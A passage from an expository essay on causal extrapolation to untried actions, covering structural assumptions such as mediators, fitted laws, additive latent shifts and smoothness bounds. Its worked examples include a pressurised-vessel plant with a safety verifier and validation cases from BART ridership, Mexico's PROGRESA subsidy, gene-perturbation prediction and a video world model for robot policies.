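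One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own goods but can't tell at once whether it has risen because demand for those goods is up or because all prices are. They produce more to the extent that prices exceed what they expected. Suppose prices rise by an average of π per period, with random variation around it, and sellers know this. Output is then

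yₜ = θβ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) − θβπ + normal output, with θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here y and p are the logarithms of output and of the general price level. The parameter β reflects how easily sellers can shift production over time, and Lucas expects it to be fairly stable. The variance of relative prices, τ², shouldn't depend much on policy either. But policy does affect π and σ², where σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect.

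Suppose θβ is 1. While policy stays the same, output in the records is about 1% higher whenever inflation is one point higher. A government that treats this as causal might permanently raise average inflation from 2% to 5%, hoping for 3% more output. Once sellers expect 5%, the first two terms cancel on average and output returns to normal. If the policy also makes prices less predictable, so that σ² triples from an initial value equal to τ², θ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the slope in the records halves.

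Investment tax credits, which governments sometimes offer firms, also show why imposing a familiar action may have an unfamiliar effect. If firms expect a credit to be permanent, they have no reason to hurry, but if they expect it to disappear soon, they invest while it lasts. In Lucas's rough calculation, switching on a credit that firms know to be brief and frequent has about seven times the effect of switching on a permanent one. With a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after five, the ratio is about 4.5, though he thinks a more realistic model of delays would reduce it somewhat. The credit is the same size in each case, but firms believe the government is following a different rule, so a model that includes only the credit itself can't correctly predict the credit's effect under every rule.

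Lucas also suggests that economists describe a policy as a rule with parameters λ and estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, θ(λ), instead of treating θ as fixed. In causal terms, this adds the policy rule to the diagram, with an arrow to people's behaviour. Something more basic than behaviour must then stay the same, such as the crew's dislike of inspections and of explosions, which we can use to work out how often they will inspect under each rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applies the idea to existing models of the American economy, simulating different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations adjust.

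This approach needs either past data under several different rules or a theory of how people respond. If nobody has put an agent in charge of venting, there are no records of how a crew behaves under one, which is the problem of missing support again. Lucas fills the gap by assuming that people's expectations match how the policy works. He thinks this is reasonable only for rules that the public knows and understands, and concludes that policymakers who want to forecast how people will respond must take them "into their confidence". If developers retrain the agent every month without telling the crew what has changed, the changes are closer to the unannounced decisions whose effects he considers unpredictable.

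How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. Keynesian economists tested whether such shifts in behaviour explained the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s, and generally looked for other explanations. The reply has also met a logical objection. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the method of Lucas and his colleague Sargent was vulnerable to Lucas's own argument. One way to see the problem is that policymakers change rules for reasons, so people can anticipate a change. Grossman's answer is to model the policymakers' choices too. For the plant, this would mean modelling the owners' choices, since a crew that expects them to switch the agent off after the first rupture may never stop inspecting.

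## Structural assumptions that reach novel actions

Transport carries the results of an action from one setting to another, so somebody must have tried the action somewhere. If no plant has ever dumped its contents, the owners have no results to carry over. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, gives two remedies for missing support, which occurs when the policy never took the action in some situations. One is to try the action in those situations. The other is to make a structural assumption, a claim about how the world produces its data that relates the untried action to the tried ones.

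### Acting through a variable with known effects

In a variant of the plant, actions affect rupture only through the pressure, which a gauge records, and nothing hidden influences both pressure and rupture. Vessels rupture in 1% of cases at normal pressure and 30% at high pressure. Nobody has dumped the contents of a working vessel, but engineers do it with a dummy vessel on a test bench and find that the pressure stays high in 10% of runs. The risk from dumping is then

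P(y | do(a\*)) = Σₘ P(y | m) P(m | do(a\*)) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.9%,

where a\* is the untried action and m is the pressure. The logs supply the first factor, because the pressure was sometimes normal and sometimes high for other reasons. The bench test supplies the second, and nobody has to rupture a vessel to get it.

A short bench test leaves a wide margin of error. If the 10% came from two high readings in 20 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 32%, which puts the risk of rupture between 1.4% and 10.2%. Because the upper end exceeds 10%, a verifier with a 10% cap on that risk would require more runs.

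The argument fails if dumping has a second route to rupture. For example, the rapidly escaping contents might chill and weaken the vessel. If that raised the risk at normal pressure from 1% to 10%, dumping would rupture 12% of vessels, and the owners couldn't detect the problem from the logs or from a bench test that only measures pressure. They can still work out how much weakening they could tolerate. If the weakening multiplied the risk by the same factor at both pressures, the total would stay under 10% for factors up to about 2.5.

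In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a drug affects a disease both directly and through a biomarker. When the drug's effect on the biomarker changes, they keep the old results for each biomarker level and reweight them. This works because an earlier trial of the same drug measured the disease rate at each level, which includes the direct effect. We have no such results for an action that nobody has tried, so we have to assume that it has no direct effect.

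Hidden confounding is easier to deal with. In the earlier version of the plant with a pressure gauge, the unrecorded fault distorts the raw logs, where ruptures occur in 8.9% of cases at low pressure and 5.3% at high pressure. If dumping left the pressure high 10% of the time, we would calculate its rupture risk as 8.6% from these figures. But the front-door formula gives the true risks when pressure is set low or high, which are 4.6% and 14.6%, and the risk of dumping is then 5.6%. To predict the risk of dumping, we therefore need the *effect* of pressure on rupture, however we obtain it.

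It also needs the effect of pressure at the levels the new action would produce. Emptying a sealed vessel can create a partial vacuum, and the logs may contain no example of one. High pressure must also have the same effect whatever caused it, or the owners will repeat the mistake about total cholesterol.

### Known laws and fitted curves

Even without a bench test, engineers may know the form of the mechanism. Suppose the outcome is g(a; θ) plus noise, where g is a known formula and θ is a set of unknown constants. Records of imposed actions then determine the average effect of an untried action if any two values of θ that give the same g for every recorded action also give the same g for the untried one. Two different actions are enough to fix a straight line, and three are enough to fix a parabola. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) remark in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects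 from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* that knowing the class of functions can make up for gaps in support.

Errors grow with distance from the data. Suppose engineers impose 10,000 random settings between 0 and 1, measure an outcome whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and fit a straight line. The line's standard error is 0.01 at a setting of 0.5 and about 0.33 at a setting of 10. More records would reduce both errors.

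More records of the same kind give much less protection against a wrong formula. Suppose the true curve has an extra term, 0.05a². Between settings of 0 and 1, the curve departs from the best straight line by less than 0.01, far too little to detect with 10,000 such records. At a setting of 10, the line is wrong by about 4.5, nearly 14 times its standard error, so an engineer who reported only the standard error would be badly overconfident.

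A law can fail in the same way when something that matters outside the fitted range is barely present within it. For example, a sealed vessel might hold air at one atmosphere and some liquid water. Between 10°C and 40°C, nearly all of the pressure comes from the air, which follows the gas law closely. A straight line through the readings at those two temperatures predicts about 2 atmospheres at 200°C. If some water were still liquid at 200°C, the real pressure would be about 17 atmospheres, because steam would contribute about 15, compared with only 0.07 at 40°C.

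An engineer can use a steam table to predict how water will behave at 200°C even if the plant's own logs don't cover that temperature, because the table records measurements that other people made there. The engineer has to know that the vessel contains water and assume that water behaves the same way in it as it did in those measurements. The wider evidence behind a physical law is why it deserves more trust than a curve fitted to the plant's logs.

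The fitted constants must also describe causal effects. If an engineer fits the correct type of curve to the operators' confounded logs, the confounding will still bias the extrapolated predictions.

### A linear effect plus additive noise

A formula for the whole route from action to outcome is a lot to ask. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, assume a simple form only for the first part of the route. An action a shifts a state Z linearly, and the state affects the outcome Y through an unknown function ℓ, which can be nonlinear:

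Z = Ma + V,  Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

Here M is a fixed matrix, and V and U are noise, with U averaging zero. For instance, the action a could be a heater setting, Z the temperature of the contents, V the variation in temperature from other causes, and Y the yield of a chemical reaction. V and U may depend on each other, so a hidden factor may affect both temperature and yield. But the logged actions must be independent of V and U, as they would be if somebody had chosen the heater settings at random.

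If we impose an untried setting a\*, neither kind of noise changes its distribution, so

E[Y | do(a\*)] = E[ℓ(Ma\* + V)].

This is again the argument about a known intermediate variable, except that linear extrapolation replaces the bench test. To use the formula, we need M, V and ℓ. Regressing the state on the action gives M, and the residual Z − Ma gives V for each record. The remaining problem is to separate ℓ from the confounding, using

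E[Y | Z = z, V = v] = ℓ(z) + λ(v),

where λ(v) is the average of U among cases with V = v. Suppose the logged actions cover the range from 0 to 1 and each unit of action raises the state by one unit. Among records with the same v, the state ranges from v to v + 1 while λ(v) stays constant, so differences in the outcome reveal the shape of ℓ over that stretch. Records with slightly different values of v cover overlapping stretches, which we can join together. The assumption that U averages zero then fixes the overall level.

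We therefore learn ℓ at every state that the logged actions and the noise can produce together, and nowhere else. An untried action is covered if

Ma\* + supp(V) ⊆ M supp(A) + supp(V),

where supp(·) means the set of values that can occur, and A is the logged action. In words, every state that could follow the new action must be one that could already have occurred in the logs.

If the noise lies between −2 and 2, the logs contain states from −2 to 3. A setting of a\* produces states from a\* − 2 to a\* + 2, which fit inside that range only if a\* is between 0 and 1. The assumptions therefore don't extend predictions to any new setting. For a\* = 1.5, the states run from −0.5 to 3.5, and the logs contain none above 3. If the noise is uniform, an eighth of cases fall above 3. The owners might still get a usable bound, because if ℓ is known to lie between 0 and 1, these cases can change the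 expected outcome by at most 0.125.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any state can occur in the logs and the theorem covers every action. But the relevant records may be extremely rare. With noise of standard deviation 1 and logged actions spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 81 in 10,000 records have a state above 3, and only about 7 in a million have a state above 5. Imposing a\* = 5 would put half of the states above 5. A log of 10,000 records would probably contain no information about that half of the outcomes, so a learning algorithm would need some other assumption to fill in ℓ there.

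Recording the state is essential. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this form can predict the same average outcome for every logged action and still differ on untried ones, even with unlimited noise and no confounding. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a world model that learns only how outcomes vary with actions, even if the world satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

#### When the state is hidden in images

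A robot usually has images or other indirect readings, X, instead of the state itself. The paper shows that the robot can still use the output of an encoder, a network that turns each reading into a list of numbers called a code, in place of the state. The encoder must give different codes to readings from different states, and its average code must change linearly with the action. Under some further conditions, these two requirements ensure that the code equals the true state up to a linear transformation and a shift. This ambiguity is harmless because regressing the code on the action transforms M to match.

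Three further conditions matter for agents. Actions must have at least as many dimensions as the state. The logged actions must fill some continuous region, so a log with only three valve positions isn't enough. Readings must also determine the state exactly.

In simulations with 10,000 records, the method followed a wavy outcome curve outside the logged range, and did better as the logged range widened. In other simulations, with up to ten dimensions, each coordinate lay between −1 and 1 in the logged actions and between −3 and −1 in the test actions. The method's errors were far lower than those of an ordinary neural network, and close to those of a version given the true state. But the simulated worlds had the form the method assumes, so these results show that it works when its assumptions are true.

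These assumptions would be false if a thermostat cut off the heater above a setting of 1. Records from settings between 0 and 1 would still show a perfectly linear effect, but extrapolating it to a setting of 5 would predict a temperature that the vessel never reaches. The assumptions also fail if higher settings make the temperature more erratic, or if operators choose settings in response to a fault.

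#### Shifts that add up

von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, extend the idea to combinations of discrete actions, such as switching off several genes in a cell. Each action shifts a hidden state by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. The theorem assumes that the hidden state is Gaussian, that the measurements determine it, and that the tested actions shift it in every direction. Unlike the previous result, it gives the whole distribution of measurements, which a verifier interested in rare disasters would prefer to an average.

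We can describe each experiment by a list with one number for each action. Suppose we have tested no action, (0, 0, 0), the first action alone, (1, 0, 0), and the second alone, (0, 1, 0). The theorem then lets us predict the effect of taking both together, (1, 1, 0), but not the effect of the third, (0, 0, 1), because no weighted combination of the tested lists produces it. In general, the new list minus a reference experiment's list must be a weighted combination of the differences between the tested lists and that reference. A dose ten times a tested one also meets this condition, which shows how strong the linearity assumption is.

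In one of the paper's examples, the first two actions shift the state by (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third shifts it by (1, 1), so the third has the same effect as the first two together. But the labels don't reveal this, so the third action's effect remains unknown even though the data determine the hidden state.

von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest relating actions through prior knowledge, for example by describing each gene with a list of numbers taken from the literature or from another model. In their illustration, the third gene's description equals the first's plus 0.2 times the second's. That makes its effect predictable, but if we combine this description with the shifts in the earlier example, the predicted shift is (1, 0.2) when the true one is (1, 1). A plausible description of an untried action can therefore produce a confident and wrong prediction.

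Their simulations were also limited by rare data. For one untried combination, the method predicted the hidden states correctly, but their centre was four standard deviations from the centre for the nearest tested action. The network that turns hidden states into measurements had hardly any training examples in that region, and its output didn't fully match the true distribution.

### Combinations of actions tried separately

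Adding shifts is one way to say that actions don't interfere with each other. Another is to say that each action multiplies the probabilities of outcomes by its own factor. Suppose the plant also has a cooling jacket. In randomised tests, 13.6% of vessels rupture with neither venting nor cooling, 5.6% with venting alone and 9.6% with cooling alone. If the two actions have separate factors,

p(y; both) ∝ p(y; venting) p(y; cooling) / p(y; neither),

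where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Venting multiplies the odds of rupture by 0.38 and cooling by 0.67, so both together give a risk of 3.8%.

If the effects add instead, venting lowers the risk by 8 percentage points and cooling by 4, leaving 1.6%. The sound vessels alone contribute that much, so this version predicts that faulty vessels never rupture. Both predictions use the same three tests and assume that the actions don't interact. They differ because they make that assumption on different scales, so an engineer who says that two effects are independent has to specify the scale.

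Even the first answer depends on what the engineers recorded. If the odds multiply separately among faulty vessels and among sound ones, and cooling lowers the risk for faulty vessels from 60% to 40%, the true risk with both actions is 3.6%. Pooling the two kinds of vessel makes the formula slightly inaccurate here, and could make it very inaccurate elsewhere.

#### Which combinations somebody has to try

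Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, work out which experiments are enough when some actions do interact. They describe the system with a factor graph, which shows which variables and which actions enter each factor of a probability distribution. Suppose there are three on/off switches, and the distribution of the measurements x is

p(x; s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁, s₂) f₂(x; s₂, s₃).

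The first and third switches share no factor. To predict what happens with all three on, we compare two experiments in which the second is on and the third is off:

p(x; 1, 1, 0) / p(x; 0, 1, 0) ∝ f₁(x; 1, 1) / f₁(x; 0, 1).

Everything that involves the third switch cancels, so turning on the first switch has the same relative effect when the third is on. Multiplying by the result with only the second and third on gives

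p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 0, 1, 1) p(x; 1, 1, 0) / p(x; 0, 1, 0).

If switches form a chain in which only neighbours share a factor, six experiments are enough to predict all eight combinations of three switches, and 20 are enough to predict all 1,024 combinations of ten. But if each pair of three switches shares a factor, predicting the effect of all three together requires experiments on all seven other combinations. The reduction in experiments comes entirely from the factors that the model leaves out.

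The theorem doesn't require a list of hidden confounders, and it allows feedback between variables. But it requires every combination, including the untried one, to have the same set of possible measurements. This is a serious limitation for safety, because it rules out combinations that produce outcomes the separate trials could not. Two chemicals that are harmless alone but explode when mixed violate this assumption. Trials of each chemical alone would include no explosions, so multiplying their results could not predict one.

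Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their methods on simulators based on two biological systems. In the first, the methods were given data from a baseline and four single interventions and had to predict the other 11 combinations. In the second, they were given data from ten single interventions and had to predict all 45 pairs. A competing method that assumed a causal diagram without feedback did best when the simulator followed that diagram, but in the second system it was much less accurate when the simulator did not. A standard method with no structural assumptions did surprisingly well in the second system, and its results were almost identical to those of linear regression, so adding the effects of single interventions was evidently a good enough approximation there.

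#### Actions imposed together for the first time

Results for each action alone may come from a mixture of experiments and ordinary logs, which brings back confounding. Kekić and colleagues give two models that agree on the logs and on experiments with either of two actions, but disagree when somebody controls both. In each model, unless somebody intervenes, the first action occurs exactly when a hidden condition holds, and the second occurs only if the first does. The outcome requires the second action, the hidden condition and a chance event, and in one model it also requires the first action. The models therefore differ only when somebody imposes the second action and prevents the first. If the hidden condition and the chance event each have probability one half, the outcome then occurs 25% of the time in the model that doesn't require the first action, and never in the one that does.

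They prove that the joint effect becomes computable if each action and its own hidden confounder make a separate contribution to the outcome, and these contributions add up. For two actions, their equations give

E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂].

Suppose a factory's output averages 12 when operators choose both of two settings, 10 when engineers impose the first and operators choose the second, and 9 when engineers impose the second and operators choose the first. Imposing both would give an average of 10 + 9 − 12 = 7. The operators had been choosing these settings when conditions were already good, which raised the average output, and the formula removes that advantage for each setting. The theorem assumes that the same combinations of settings occur in the logs and in the experiments, so it applies to settings that nobody has imposed together only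 if they have already occurred together.

#### A more general condition

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) brings many of these results into one framework. An action changes the distribution of a hidden state, and the state produces the measurements. For each action, the paper compares every state's log-probability with its log-probability under a reference action. Two models that agree on the tested actions also agree on an untried action exactly when these comparisons match for that action too.

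They need not match, just as the plant's logs are consistent with any risk of rupture from dumping. Yi and colleagues therefore need an assumption that links the actions. The one they study covers any action whose description is a weighted average of the descriptions of tested actions, with negative weights allowed.

If on/off actions interact only in pairs, with no additional effects from larger groups, then the outcomes of the baseline, each single action and each pair determine the outcome of every combination. For ten actions, that means 56 experiments instead of 1,024.

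The theorem assumes that we know each tested distribution exactly, and small errors can ruin the prediction. To predict the log odds of rupture with all ten actions on, we add the results for the 45 pairs, subtract eight times each of the ten single results, and add 36 times the baseline. If the estimates have independent errors of equal size, the prediction's error is about 44 times as large. With rupture rates near 5% and 10,000 trials of each of the 56 combinations, the predicted odds could easily be wrong by a factor of seven or eight. The error grows much less for combinations of three or four actions, so the structural assumption is more useful for small departures from tested combinations than for large ones.

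### Smoothness and distance

Engineers who can't defend any formula may still believe that similar actions have similar effects. In its simplest form, this assumption limits how fast the effect f can change:

|f(a\*) − f(a)| ≤ L · d(a\*, a),

where d is the distance between a tested action a and the untried action a\*, and L is the largest possible change per unit of distance. Each tested action gives an interval for f(a\*), and the answer must lie in all of them.

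Suppose randomised tests show a rupture risk of 13.6% with the valve at position 0 and 5.6% at position 1. If the risk can change by at most 10 percentage points per unit, then at position 1.2 it lies between 3.6% and 7.6%. At position 2, which stood for dumping in an earlier example, it lies between 0 and 15.6%. A verifier that caps the risk at 10% could approve positions from 1 to 1.44, but not dumping.

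We could instead limit the curvature by assuming that the slope changes by at most 10 percentage points per unit for each unit of distance. A straight line through the two tests predicts 4% at position 1.2, and the curvature limit allows an error of 1.2 points either way. At position 2, the line predicts an impossible −2.4%, with an allowed error of 10 points, so the risk lies between 0 and 7.6%. The verifier could now approve dumping. The data are the same and both limits seem modest, so the decision depends on which limit we assume, and we can't determine that from the two tests.

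The tests show that L is at least 8, because the risk fell by 8 points over one unit, but they can't rule out a much larger L elsewhere. Engineers also can't get L by measuring how fast a trained network's predictions change, since a network can be smooth where the world isn't. If a vessel held until the valve reached position 1.7 and then cracked, the risk would change faster than any reasonable L allows.

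The bounds also depend on how distance is measured. Two computer commands can differ by a single character even though one lists files and the other deletes them. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues assume no smoothness at all, which suits interventions that come in categories, such as which gene to switch off. Even where distances make sense, covering the space of actions takes many more tests as the number of settings grows. Testing one setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 takes 11 tests, but testing every combination of six such settings takes about 1.8 million.

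### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Reach | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| The action works only through a recorded variable whose effects are known | Any action whose effect on that variable somebody has measured | The action has another route to the outcome |
| A known law or formula | Any action for which the same law holds | A term too small to notice in the logs becomes large |
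| A linear effect on the state, plus additive noise | Actions leading to states that noise has already produced in the logs | The effect levels off, or the relevant records are too rare |
| Effects that factorise or add up | Untried combinations of tried actions | The actions interact, or the engineers choose the wrong scale |
| Smoothness | Actions near tried ones, with bounds that widen with distance | The effect has a threshold, or the measure of distance is misleading |

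## Predictions about novel actions compared with outcomes

Some researchers have fitted a model to data that didn't include an action, then compared its predictions with what happened when somebody took the action. These comparisons are rare, but they show which structural assumptions were consistent with the actual outcomes. The examples here come from transport, schooling, cell biology and robotics.

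### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden used a new electric railway in the San Francisco area, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), to test a new way of forecasting travel. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that planners mostly relied on gravity models, in which the number of trips between two zones rises with the size of the zones and falls with the travel time between them. These models were of little use for predicting the effects of a new railway. McFadden's team instead surveyed commuters before BART opened and modelled how each chose a way of getting to work.

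Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, describes the model. Each option i gets a score Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of its cost, the minutes on board, the minutes of walking and so on. The probability that a commuter chooses it is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where j runs over all the options that the commuter has. The weights came from 771 commuters who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. In the fitted model, a minute of walking put people off about as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus.

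None of these commuters could take BART, but a train journey also has a cost and takes time. The researchers could therefore score the train with the same weights and add it to the list of options. Doing so assumes that an untried action works only through variables whose effects we know. Anything the model left out, such as comfort, had to matter as much for BART as it did for buses.

The formula also assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares. Suppose 80% of commuters drive and 20% take the bus, and a railway opens that is just like the bus. We would expect the bus and the railway to share the bus passengers. But the formula gives driving, bus and rail weights of 4, 1 and 1, so public transport's share rises from 20% to 33%.

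McFadden reports that his model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

Train's paper shows how much the option of walking to a BART station mattered by giving the predictions with and without it.

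| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, without those who walked to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | | |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

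With all options included, the model predicted that 12.3% would take BART, and 6.8% did. McFadden's famous published forecast matches the last two columns to the decimal, so it appears to be the same calculation, which leaves out the option that the model got most wrong. The researchers could only have known to leave that option out after BART opened.

Train had a good reason to do the second calculation. If one option has a peculiarity the model can't represent, the model may still correctly predict how the people who don't choose that option divide among the others. The calculation is useful for finding where a model went wrong, but it doesn't forecast how many people will take the train.

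Offsetting errors contributed surprisingly little. With all options included, the model overpredicted walking to BART by 6.9 points, and its underprediction of reaching BART by bus or car offset only about 1.4 points of that. With walking to BART excluded, the predictions for reaching it by bus and by car are each close to the truth, so there is little error to cancel. A mistake in the data may have helped slightly. The walking times to buses came from a simulated network with more bus lines than existed, so they were too short and made buses look too attractive. If correcting this moved the surplus bus passengers to the other options in proportion, BART would gain about 0.2 points.

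The match was also close partly by luck. The shares imply a sample of 635 commuters, of whom 43 took BART, including four who walked to it. Excluding those four, the actual share of 6.2% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so even a perfect model would usually have missed by more than a tenth of a point.

To explain the error in predicting how many commuters would walk to BART, Train first suspected the formula's assumption about proportions. He tried two models in which a commuter chooses between driving, sharing a car and public transport before choosing a kind of public transport. They overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the assumption explained at most part of the error. He then tested whether commuters valued minutes of walking, waiting or riding differently for BART than for buses. He found no significant difference,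 but with four walkers in the sample, only a large one would have shown up. A model fitted after the opening did give walking to BART a significant penalty that none of the measured attributes explained. Something the model left out made walking to BART less attractive than walking to a bus, and data from before the opening could not have revealed how much less. Train calls these conclusions tentative.

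The test was also easier than a real forecast in that the researchers didn't have to predict who would be commuting in 1975. They applied the old weights to a sample of commuters taken after BART opened.

### A school subsidy that no family had received

In 1997 the Mexican government started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. The payments averaged about 55 US dollars a month, or a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to serve as controls.

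Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the subsidy without any model of behaviour. Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used the trial to test a model. They fitted it to data on the control families, and on the other families before the payments began, so nobody in the data used for fitting had received a subsidy. They then predicted the subsidy's effect with the model and compared the prediction with the trial's result. They published the final version in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

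Such data can contain information about the effect of a subsidy, even though the direct cost of schooling didn't vary, because many of the children could work and their wages varied. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a payment for going to school changes the same trade-off that a difference in wages does.

In a simplified version, suppose the parents earn 200 pesos a week and their child could earn 50. The family has 200 if the child goes to school and 250 if the child works. A subsidy of 30 for attending school raises the first total to 230 and leaves the second at 250. A second family with no subsidy has the same totals if the parents earn 230 and the child could earn 20. If families care only about these totals and are otherwise alike, we can predict what the first family would do with the subsidy from what the second family does without it. In general, a family with income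 Y, child wage w and subsidy s has the same totals as an unsubsidized family with income Y + s and child wage w − s.

This method has two limits. Villages with low child wages may differ in other ways that affect schooling, which would confound the comparison. Also, if the subsidy is 60 pesos and the child could earn only 50, we would need to observe a family whose child earns −10 pesos. No such family exists, so the prediction has to come from the assumed form of the parents' preferences.

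Todd and Wolpin's own model is much more elaborate. A couple decides when to have children, and then whether each child up to the age of 15 attends school, works or stays at home. The parents value consumption, the number of children they have, and the children's schooling and time at home. Couples also face random shocks and differ permanently in ways the researchers can't observe. The model is built on the parents' preferences, following Lucas's suggestion to start from something more basic than observed behaviour, because preferences should stay the same when a policy changes.

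Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions were close to the experimental results. Because officials had assigned the villages at random, the families used to fit the model came from the same population as those who got the subsidy. Differences between the two groups therefore could not have explained a large prediction error, so such an error would have been evidence against the model.

The result is stronger evidence than a good fit to the training data, as Todd and Wolpin argue, because modellers commonly adjust a model until it fits those data. But the test still used data that already existed. The last survey dates from November 1999, and Todd and Wolpin's working paper from April 2002. Although the results were kept out of the fitting procedure, knowledge of them could still have influenced the choice of model.

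#### What other researchers disputed

The comparison assumes that control families didn't expect to receive the subsidy later. They joined the programme about two years after the others, and parents who expected this might have kept a child in school to be ready for it. Todd and Wolpin rely on officials' assurances that survey staff took care not to tell control families they would join. They also reason that such expectations could have affected behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme started. The model fits both years about equally well, so they see no strong evidence that expectations affected behaviour.

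In *Education Choices in Mexico*, first circulated in 2001 and revised in 2010, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago raise the more basic objection that a peso from the grant may not have the same effect as a peso of lost wages. An extra peso might be worth more to a family when a child is at school, for example if the family then has to pay for shoes and books. The two families in the simplified example would then behave differently even though their totals match. Researchers can't tell whether this is so from data without a subsidy. Attanasio and colleagues therefore included the villages that received the grant when they fitted their own model, which let them estimate the two effects separately. As a result, they could no longer use the trial as an independent test the way Todd and Wolpin did.

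They also found that the programme raised children's wages in the villages that received it. With more children in school, fewer were looking for work, and employers had to pay more for those who were. Higher wages would draw some children back out of school, making the effect smaller than if only one family had received the subsidy. A model that ignores this should overestimate the effect if it is otherwise right. So when such a model closely matches the trial, the match alone can't show whether the rise in wages made little difference to schooling or another error offset it.

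Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of policies that nobody had tried. These included halving and doubling the subsidy, paying only for the higher grades, giving a single bonus for finishing junior secondary school, and giving money with no school requirement. The trial supports the prediction for half the subsidy, which changes the same trade-off by a smaller amount, much more than the prediction for the bonus. The effect of a bonus years in the future depends on how much parents care about money they will get later, which the trial hardly tested. The model also predicts how many children families would have if the programme had existed throughout their lives, which the trial was too short to check. Attanasio and colleagues object that this part of the model relies entirely on existing differences between families, which may have had other causes.

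Todd and Wolpin mention a similar, earlier test by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), who studied workers at a firm whose pension plan encouraged them to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to older workers who retired. A model in which workers plan ahead, fitted to data from before 1982, predicted the number of departures better than a standard statistical model without such planning. When Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast the later careers of young men, though, their structural model was more accurate than a non-structural one for white-collar employment but less accurate for blue-collar employment.

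### Genes that nobody had switched on together

Cell biologists can test far more novel actions than economists can. They can increase or reduce a gene's activity and measure how thousands of other genes respond, but there are too many combinations of genes to test them all. Several groups have therefore trained large neural networks to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested these predictions in *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines*. They compared seven deep-learning models, including five "foundation models" trained on large collections of cells, with deliberately simple rules. In one dataset, experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single-gene experiments and half of the pairs,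 then predicted the effects of the other half.

The simple rule for pairs adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the rule predicts that both together multiply it by six. The rule uses no data on pairs, but every deep-learning model had a larger error.

The researchers also tested whether the methods could identify pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. The additive rule can't identify any, since it predicts that every pair's effect equals the sum. But the neural networks were no better at finding these interactions than a rule that predicts no change from an untreated cell.

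For genes that nobody had changed even singly, there are no separate effects to add. The networks did not consistently beat a simple linear model on these genes, or even a rule that predicts the average response to the genes in the training data. The label of such an untried action gives no information about its effect, so a network has to get that information from other data, such as the activity of genes in ordinary cells. Those data were evidently not enough for the models tested.

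The additive rule has the lowest average error because most responses are close to additive. Some genes do interact, though, and we can learn little about these exceptions from the average. They may matter most to somebody looking for drug combinations that kill a tumour, or checking for ones that harm the patient.

### Robots tested in generated video

A video world model generates what a robot's cameras would show if the robot made certain movements. Developers would like to use these models to test a robot's control policy without real trials, which are slow and sometimes dangerous. At each step, the policy takes the generated images as input and outputs movements, and the model generates the next images.

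In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers compared predictions from a version of the video generator Veo with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. They had trained the model further on robot recordings so that it could follow a sequence of robot poses and generate four consistent camera views. People watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

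#### Familiar scenes

The first comparison involved eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. The scenes resembled those in the training data, although the positions of objects and the wording of instructions varied. There were 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and each episode lasted eight seconds.

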